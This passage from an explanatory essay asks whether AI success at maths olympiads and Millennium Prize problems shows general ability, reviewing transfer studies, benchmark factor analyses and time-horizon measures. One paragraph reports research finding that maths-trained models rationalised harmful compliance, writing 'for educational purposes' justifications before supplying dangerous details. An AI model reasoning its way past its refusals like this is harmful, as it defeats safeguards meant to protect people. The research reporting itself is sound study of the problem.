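| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 points | Olympiad organisers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 points | Announced by Huawei |
| 2026 | AxiomProver | 42 points | Lean; total reported by Das |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 points | Other AI models, in Cline's test |

In 2025 the general-purpose models and a formal prover solved the same five problems, and in 2026 both kinds of system solved all six. A system that does little except prove theorems can therefore get a perfect score. A system without general ability now has a high chance of winning gold, so the medal has become weak evidence of general intelligence. These results also refute the strongest claim behind Patel's question in 2023, that only a general intelligence could solve such problems, unless AxiomProver counts as one.

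The olympiad results weaken Sanderson's comparison with Go. AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, and nobody would have expected a system built for conversation to beat the best Go players. At the olympiad, however, models that people also use for correspondence and programming did as well as the specialist systems. The two kinds of system have also grown more alike. Some provers now use a general-purpose model to plan a proof in prose, break it into smaller parts and revise them when Lean finds an error, while Google trained its general-purpose model on theorem-proving data. AxiomProver and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 42, so one cannot tell from the score alone whether a system can also do unrelated work, such as drafting a contract.

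## Whether mathematical skill goes with other skills

The general-purpose models that did well at the olympiad can also write programs and answer questions about medicine. This fits Patel's 2023 argument that mathematical insight underlies other work. But companies also train their models on programming and medicine, so those skills may come entirely from that training.

Therefore, even if models with high mathematics scores tend to have high scores elsewhere, training a model on mathematics may not make it better at other things.

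### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models that anyone can download with the models their developers started from. The tests covered mathematics, including olympiad problems, and reasoning about programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare. They also covered what the researchers called non-reasoning tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and following instructions exactly.

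Their Transferability Index compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gains in mathematics. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the old score, and the index for a group of tests is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If training raises a mathematics score from 20 to 40, a relative gain of 100%, and a programming score from 30 to 36, a gain of 20%, the index for programming is 20. A negative index would mean that the model got worse at programming.

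Models trained by reinforcement learning usually had positive indices. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at non-reasoning tasks. One of these, S1.1-7B, had an index of −166, so its relative losses were larger than its relative gains in mathematics. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the survey could not show that the training method caused the difference.

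Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores out of 100.

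| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods improved mathematics and other reasoning, but the model trained on worked solutions lost more than half its score on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues looked at which words each kind of training had made more likely. When they asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 words or word fragments in the response, while training on worked solutions had changed 158. Many of the 158 were words used in long calculations, such as "wait" and "alternatively", that don't belong in a resignation email.

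The gains from reinforcement learning were also less general than the averages suggest. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and this one test accounts for most of the reported index of 79.6 for other reasoning. Without it, the index would be about 15.

The base model may also have been better at planning than its score of 10.7 implied. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3 for the same base model on the same benchmark. A base model has mainly learned to continue text, so a scoring program may mark it wrong because it does not state its answer in the expected form. Training on mathematics problems could teach it to finish with a clear answer, which would raise its scores on many tests without making it better at the subjects they cover.

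Results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, strengthen this suspicion. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's average score on twelve other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, a slightly larger gain than in mathematics. About four fifths of that gain came from three of the tasks, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the first score is about what random guessing would give. Since the training covered only mathematics, the model probably knew many of the answers beforehand.

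### How far the result depends on the method and the model

Experiments in 2026 confirmed that training on mathematics can improve other skills, but weakened the conclusion that only reinforcement learning does this. Hou and colleagues pointed out that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning more data. In their set-up, the model made eight attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, while a model trained on worked solutions saw only one solution per problem. When they instead trained a model on about 138,000 written attempts, including some 98,000 with wrong answers, it did about as well outside mathematics as the model trained by reinforcement learning. With a suitable mixture of attempts from two different models, it did better than the reinforcement learning model.

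The length of training matters too. Huan and colleagues trained on their worked solutions for one and a half passes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 worked solutions, and after one pass they also found weak or negative effects outside mathematics. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%. Early in training, the models wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths, but later answers were shorter and more accurate.

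Larger models gained more from the same data. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion versions improved less, and the 1.7-billion version gained little or got worse, even at mathematics. The most capable commercial models are probably much larger than any of these, so experiments on small models may underestimate how much the commercial models would gain.

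Training on the same problems can also affect two models quite differently. Cheng and colleagues used Huan's mathematics problems for reinforcement learning on both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
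| Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Cheng and colleagues used 11 tests outside mathematics and programming. Qwen improved on six of them and Gemma on two, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on six of the 11. Gemma is a weak test of transfer because its mathematics hardly improved. Qwen's more informative results show more transfer than the comparison with Go would predict, but far less than would be required for Patel's original argument, since training that more than doubled its score on one contest made it worse at using tools and following instructions.

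Some of what models carry over from mathematics to other tasks is harmful. Ren and colleagues found that training models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems made them more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Before this training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, write a justification such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning, and then supply the harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after training, compared with 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and applied this habit to the rules against answering.

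Most of these experiments rewarded correct final answers, whereas the olympiad requires proofs. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because it trained a model to prove theorems using textbooks. On a test of learning from supplied material, the model gained 4.5 points in reasoning about specialist knowledge and 1.2 points in applying systems of rules. The paper describes the transfer as selective and suggests that rewarding valid derivations may not teach a model to follow a prescribed workflow, which office work often requires.

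### What carries over

The evidence suggests that training on other subjects helps mathematics at least as much as training on mathematics helps them, which counts against the idea that other skills depend specially on mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on solutions to programming problems instead of mathematics problems, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% it reached after training on mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on data from four domains, and every copy gained about 20 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Science scores improved less readily after training on other subjects.

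Training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematical skill. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on puzzles in which a solution must satisfy a list of constraints. The share of hard olympiad-style problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, a player might try 25 × 3 − 7, get 68, go back, and find 25 + 3 × 7. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but the training raised the model's AIME score to 41.7% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The same model learned much less from mathematics solutions when the researchers removed the exploratory reasoning and kept only the final explanations.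 The model therefore seems to benefit from practice at trying an approach, checking it and going back, which many tasks besides mathematics also provide.

Cheng and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In their mathematical model, an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In the limiting case they studied, training leaves only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and keeps those in their old proportions. Suppose that on a new task an AI would calculate step by step 20% of the time, search systematically 30%, and reason by analogy 50%. If training on mathematics favours calculation and search equally over analogy, the AI will afterwards calculate 40% of the time and search 60%. Its chance of choosing the right strategy doubles on tasks that only a search can solve, but falls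 from 50% to zero on tasks that require an analogy.

Real training does not go that far, but some evidence fits. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after mathematics training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One question asked for a program to find every place where one piece of text appears near another. All 16 programs written before training compared each pair of places directly. After training on mathematics alone, 11 of the 16 programs used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the list it is searching.

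Giving a model many attempts at each problem shows how much it could already do before training. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. Training therefore made the model more reliable at finding some solutions it had rarely found before, but made others harder to find. This is a real improvement for a user who wants one good answer, though it is a weaker effect than teaching the model new ways to think. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

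### Reducing many scores to a few dimensions

The claim that mathematics scores go along with other scores is easier to test, because researchers can use published results for existing models. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

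When many scores rise and fall together, a few numbers can summarise most of them. Here are four imaginary models with scores in mathematics and law.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Average | Mathematics minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 | +5 |

The mean in each subject is 50. The squared distances of the eight scores from 50 add up to 4,200, which measures how much the scores vary. Replacing both of a model's scores with their average changes each score by 5 points, so the squared errors add up to 8 × 25 = 200. The average therefore accounts for 1 − 200/4,200, or about 95%, of the variation. The last column, which shows whether a model is better at mathematics or law, accounts for the other 5%.

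Principal component analysis does the same thing with any number of tests. It finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the combination uncorrelated with the first that accounts for the most variation, and so on. Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind its 39-benchmark index of AI capabilities. The main component accounted for about half the variation. It gave positive weight to every benchmark, with similar weights for science, mathematics and programming, so Epoch AI called it general capability.

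The next component was small and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were better than expected for their general capability at office tasks and computer use, and worse than expected at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and thought it reflected Anthropic's priorities. So if two models have equal general capability, the one that is better at advanced mathematics may be worse at using a computer.

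Other researchers have also found a dominant dimension, although its size depends on the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The share was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 90% in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covered 19 models and five benchmarks. These shares are higher than the 40–60% typical in people.

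Krakauer also found signs that the dimension was becoming less dominant. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. This drop would fit the view that recent training has made models more specialised. But the earlier group had only eight models and the later group four, so a single unusual model could have produced much of the change.

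A larger study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), analysed a leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which involved professional tasks or long sequences of actions with software tools. Among the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12, one component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and did not form a separate factor.

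Zhu then tried to predict each work score from a model's other scores. Three factors predicted slightly better than one, at least with the statistical methods that predicted best overall, so a single number leaves out some useful information. The results give some support to the idea that models good at academic tests are also good at work, as Patel's original view predicts. However, Zhu's academic benchmarks covered general knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions, with no category for contest mathematics.

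### How long a task models can complete

Correlations compare models with one another, so they cannot show whether a single model is much better at one kind of task than another. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at computer use, the rankings of models on the two could still agree perfectly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses a scale that allows comparisons between fields, called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

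METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. The method assumes that the odds of success shrink by a fixed factor whenever task length doubles. On METR's own software tasks, the factor was about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. Where only an overall score was available, METR looked for the horizon that would produce that score, given the lengths of the benchmark's tasks.

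In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in contest mathematics, science questions and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that could solve mathematics problems that take people an hour or more could only handle computer tasks that take them about a minute. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling much more slowly, about every 20 months.

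The figures for computer use only partly fit Patel's theory about tasks that are hard to repeat. METR found a large gap between computer use and mathematics, but time horizons were growing about as fast in both. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months each, so computer use seemed to be two years behind rather than stalled. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its developers, which suggests that some of the difficulty was in controlling the screen and had little to do with reasoning or practice.

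METR treated each of these estimates as noisy, because many task lengths were guesses and computer use had few benchmarks. Benchmarks also tend to cover work that is easy to run and score, which makes it easier to train for. METR noted that benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

In January 2026, METR updated its main estimates with a revised set of tasks, and the long-term doubling time stayed at about seven months (METR, 2026). Those tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the update provides little evidence about how mathematics compares with other fields. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes AI abilities as jagged and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

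### Why scores could rise together anyway

Suppose an AI company has one team working on mathematics and another on law. With every release, each team raises the model's score in its subject by 10 points, and neither team's work affects the other subject. After five releases, the two scores will be perfectly correlated, and a single dimension will account for all of the variation. An outsider who saw only the scores could easily conclude that one underlying ability was growing.

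Epoch AI described two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI took the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thought companies' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence, though companies might buy such data even if training generalised well.

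Krakauer argued that language models are not like independent people taking a test, because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, the models learn from much of the same text, and companies train with well-known benchmarks in mind. All of these can make scores rise together.

Researchers can remove part of this effect by adjusting for release date. In the example of the two teams, this would remove the whole correlation. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After adjusting for it, the factor explained about 60% of the variation common to the tests, down from 74.5%. So general improvement over time explains some of the pattern, but not most of it.

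The remaining 60% is not conclusive either. Of two models released on the same day, the one from the richer company may have had more computing power and better data for every subject. Zhu also counted the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate configurations, and extra reasoning can raise many scores at once. Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. If training on mathematics improved other skills a little more each year, that improvement would also look like an effect of the date.

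Training a model on mathematics could improve its other skills even if the correlation between mathematical skill and those skills is low. For example, if companies that spent more on mathematics spent less on law, a comparison of their finished models could hide a benefit of mathematics training to legal skill.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The best way to find out what mathematics contributes is to train otherwise identical models with and without it, then test them on tasks unlike either mathematics or the usual benchmarks. The transfer experiments only partly do this, because most compare a model that has had extra training with one that has had none. A better design would give several copies of the same base model equal amounts of extra training, with mathematics included for only some of them.

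| Copy | Extra training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Contest problems and proofs | – |
| Other reasoning | Programs or puzzles of similar difficulty | Practice at reasoning in general |
| Answering tests | Simple questions in the same format | Learning how to present an answer |

*GlyphBench* (2026) uses a similar design. It trains separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on games, mathematics and programming, then compares them on a collection of reasoning tasks called Reasoning Gym. But the mathematics training uses only 100 problems, and the reasoning tasks are closer to mathematics than most jobs are.

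The tests would have to be further from mathematics, such as learning accounting software or editing an interview, and the judges should not know which copy of the model had done the work. The researchers should choose the tasks before training begins, so that they cannot pick the ones where mathematics happened to help. They would also need many tasks, because if two copies each succeed on about half of 200, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several percentage points. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much the results vary, and testing several sizes of model would show whether transfer keeps growing with scale, as Ren and colleagues found.

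All the copies would still have been trained on a lot of mathematics while learning to predict text. A stricter experiment would also replace the mathematics in that stage with the same amount of other writing. This would require a full training run for each version, and the experimenters would have to decide whether a physics textbook or company accounts count as mathematics.

If the copy trained on mathematics did clearly better than both others at the accounting and editing tasks, Patel would have been right that learning mathematics improves other work. If the copy trained on programs or puzzles did equally well, and both beat the copy trained only on simple questions, the benefit would come from practice at reasoning, of which mathematics is just one convenient source. If all three did about the same, the high correlations between benchmarks would have to come mostly from something else,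 such as companies' separate efforts to improve each skill.

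## What AI models could and could not do after the medals

In 2023 Patel expected an AI that could win olympiad gold to be able to take over a substantial fraction of human jobs, and he gave video animators as one example. AI won gold in July 2025. That October, Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 paid remote projects from professional freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. (An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps.) The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. The agents were commercial products, weaker than the experimental models that had won gold, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the result is very far from what Patel had expected.

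In June 2026, Patel asked Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether there could still be lots of tasks in the economy that AI couldn't automate, even after it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Sanderson said this was hard to answer without knowing what the solution would look like. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem less than three months later, and a second in November.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

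The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous rather than as individual molecules. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether the equations always keep a fluid's motion smooth if it starts out smooth, or whether they allow its speed to grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

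OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can happen. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. A vortex forms, spirals inward and becomes long and thin while it spins faster and faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. As a simplified example, suppose a region halves in width in every direction while its speed doubles. It then holds an eighth as much fluid, and each kilogram has four times the energy, so its total energy halves. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, and the difficulty is making them cancel precisely. If they didn't, the outside force would have to become infinite too, and a breakdown would be unsurprising.

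On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI's researchers began using groups of agents running a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. The researchers also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

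The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important AI proof so far by a significant margin.

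The rumour had come from the work of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. According to Willison (2026), they had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

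Interviewing Noam Brown, Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) calculated that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through 130 billion tokens (about 270 tokens a minute). Brown said that dividing a problem among many agents is less efficient than giving it to one, because no single agent has all the information, but it saves a great deal of time. Axios reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars" (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison estimated that all the tokens in the project, including those for other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million.

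Most jobs could not use ten thousand agents at once. The agents can try different approaches to a theorem because a failed attempt has no consequences, but they can't all negotiate with the same supplier. A company would also rarely pay millions of dollars for four days of one employee's work. The result shows what AI can do with a precisely stated problem and a huge budget, but it is much weaker evidence of what AI can do as an ordinary employee.

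### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one whole number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln(x) for all the whole numbers from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, which is 129 more than the true number, 78,498. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, the error for primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He thought that all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line.

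AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving it within three months. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a related result while trying. By October AI had proved that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies within 3/8 of the critical line, where the hypothesis places them all. On 20 November Alpöge released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code came with only a four-page note.

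Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge explained who had contributed what. He started with a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem in which he combined two quite different ideas, and then worked out which situation in the real problem corresponded to it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

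The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions, so he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, but if every root counts three times, as 2 does in (x − 2)³, there can be at most four different roots. The number of times a root counts is called its multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions. Mathematicians can detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, because a triple root is also a root of the first two derivatives.

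No one can differentiate a whole number in this way, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for multiplicity. They used theta lifts, an established method of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain replaced one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and said that Claude had made tens of comparable contributions.

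| Proof | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Chose the problems, assigned agents to them and circulated promising ideas | Solved the simpler problem, then found the full proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Combined two ideas in a simplified problem and found the matching situation in the real one | Suggested the long chain of lifts and many other steps |

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for some caution about his account. But he was also giving away credit that he had a strong incentive to keep, since the result was the most famous of his career.

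### Connecting fields or building a theory

Sanderson had said in advance that he would learn much about AI's prospects in office work from an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if the proof built a major new theory instead of connecting known fields.

Sanderson's example of a connection came from a conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had found a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei. An AI that knows both subjects should be able to notice such a resemblance without a conversation. Sanderson pointed out that finding hidden links between fields is not what dissatisfied users of AI video editors need from them.

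Sanderson's example of theory-building was Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is easy to state, but its proof relies on two large bodies of work, one on elliptic curves and one on modular forms. He called them mountains and said people had to build both before anyone could ask the question that connects them. Patel added that an AI able to build such a mountain would have transformative effects even if it couldn't do everything office workers do.

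The Navier–Stokes proof fits neither description very well. OpenAI describes the proof's main achievement as an intricate example, a flow whose forces balance exactly as it breaks down. The Riemann proof is closer to a connection between fields. It adapts Stepanov's argument, uses known theta lifts, and began as a combination of two ideas. On this reading, Sanderson would answer Patel's question by saying that many jobs could easily remain out of reach.

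However, it is too early to be sure. Alpöge described one of the two original ideas as "new and shocking", and an idea can start a theory long after someone first uses it, as Galois's did. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. Its second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The length of the original proof is a poor measure of how much new mathematics it contains. Within five days of its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

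### How many problems AI has solved

AI has solved many problems besides the two famous proofs, which could be exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

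djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is only good at finding counterexamples, which a search through enough cases can turn up. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had attempted about 4,000. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. No mathematician could have done anything like this, but the model failed on most of the problems it tried, fully solving only about 6%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the huge effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof is not typical.

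djbinder also thought the comparison with Go breaks down at this point. Professional Go players still have opponents to play, however strong the machines become. A theorem stays proved, and others can build on it. AI's success in mathematics could therefore affect the rest of the economy in a way that its success at Go could not, through the uses that people or other AI systems find for the results.

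Practical use of the October results has hardly begun. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. Plus Magazine reassured readers that a possible breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations does not affect the settings in which engineers use them.

### What mathematicians still have to do

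Mathematicians should be among the first to notice if AI can replace workers wherever it is strong enough. The pseudonymous writer dynomight estimated in October 2026 that AI had made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it could often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) explained that the work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving, writing up the results and reorganising them until they are clear. AI was good at some of these tasks and still pretty bad at others. dynomight compared this to a flight from London to Rome, where a plane ten times as fast would not make the whole journey ten times shorter because travellers would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

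The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can raise productivity. Someone who becomes 50% more productive does three hours' work in two. If AI does its part of that work instantly, that part used to take one hour. Making AI faster at the same part would gain nothing, so any further improvement would have to come from the other two hours.

Other mathematicians describe similar limits. Pixton (2026) wrote in August that AI had become a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics that year, but still a relatively small one. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses AI to look for references, write code and attempt proofs, and has found that it still needs considerable supervision. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically himself. Both wrote before the Riemann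 proof, and Pixton also wrote before the Navier–Stokes proof, so their experience may already be out of date.

Explaining a proof has so far been harder for AI than finding one. Lean had confirmed that Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was correct, but Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' English explanation of it was barely readable. The two men had to work through it step by step and rewrite it. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who had tried to read a paper in OpenAI's October release on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

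These complaints are relevant to Patel's question because many jobs involve explaining things well, which requires an idea of what the reader already knows. In 2023 Sanderson said that AI's inability to understand another person's point of view was one of the things keeping it from replacing people. A model can now be far better than any mathematician at finding a proof but worse than most of them at explaining to a colleague why the proof works.

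Choosing what to study may also remain with people for longer. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to treating mathematicians as spectators who can only ask what will happen to their field, and prefers to ask what they want to happen. But his claim is about who should decide, so it would hold even if AI had excellent judgement. Some mathematicians expect the remaining differences in ability between AI and people to disappear quickly. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive.

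### Forecasting and persuasion

The best evidence for Patel's original view comes from skills very different from mathematics. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won the contest before. AFP reported the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives a closer comparison, using questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Forecasting requires weighing incomplete evidence about politics, business and other matters that no one can settle by deduction. Sutton had argued that mathematics differs from the empirical world because its consequences can be worked out from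 assumptions. AI's progress at forecasting suggests that this difference is less of an obstacle than he thought.

Persuasion is even further from olympiad problems. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money, measured by what donors actually gave.

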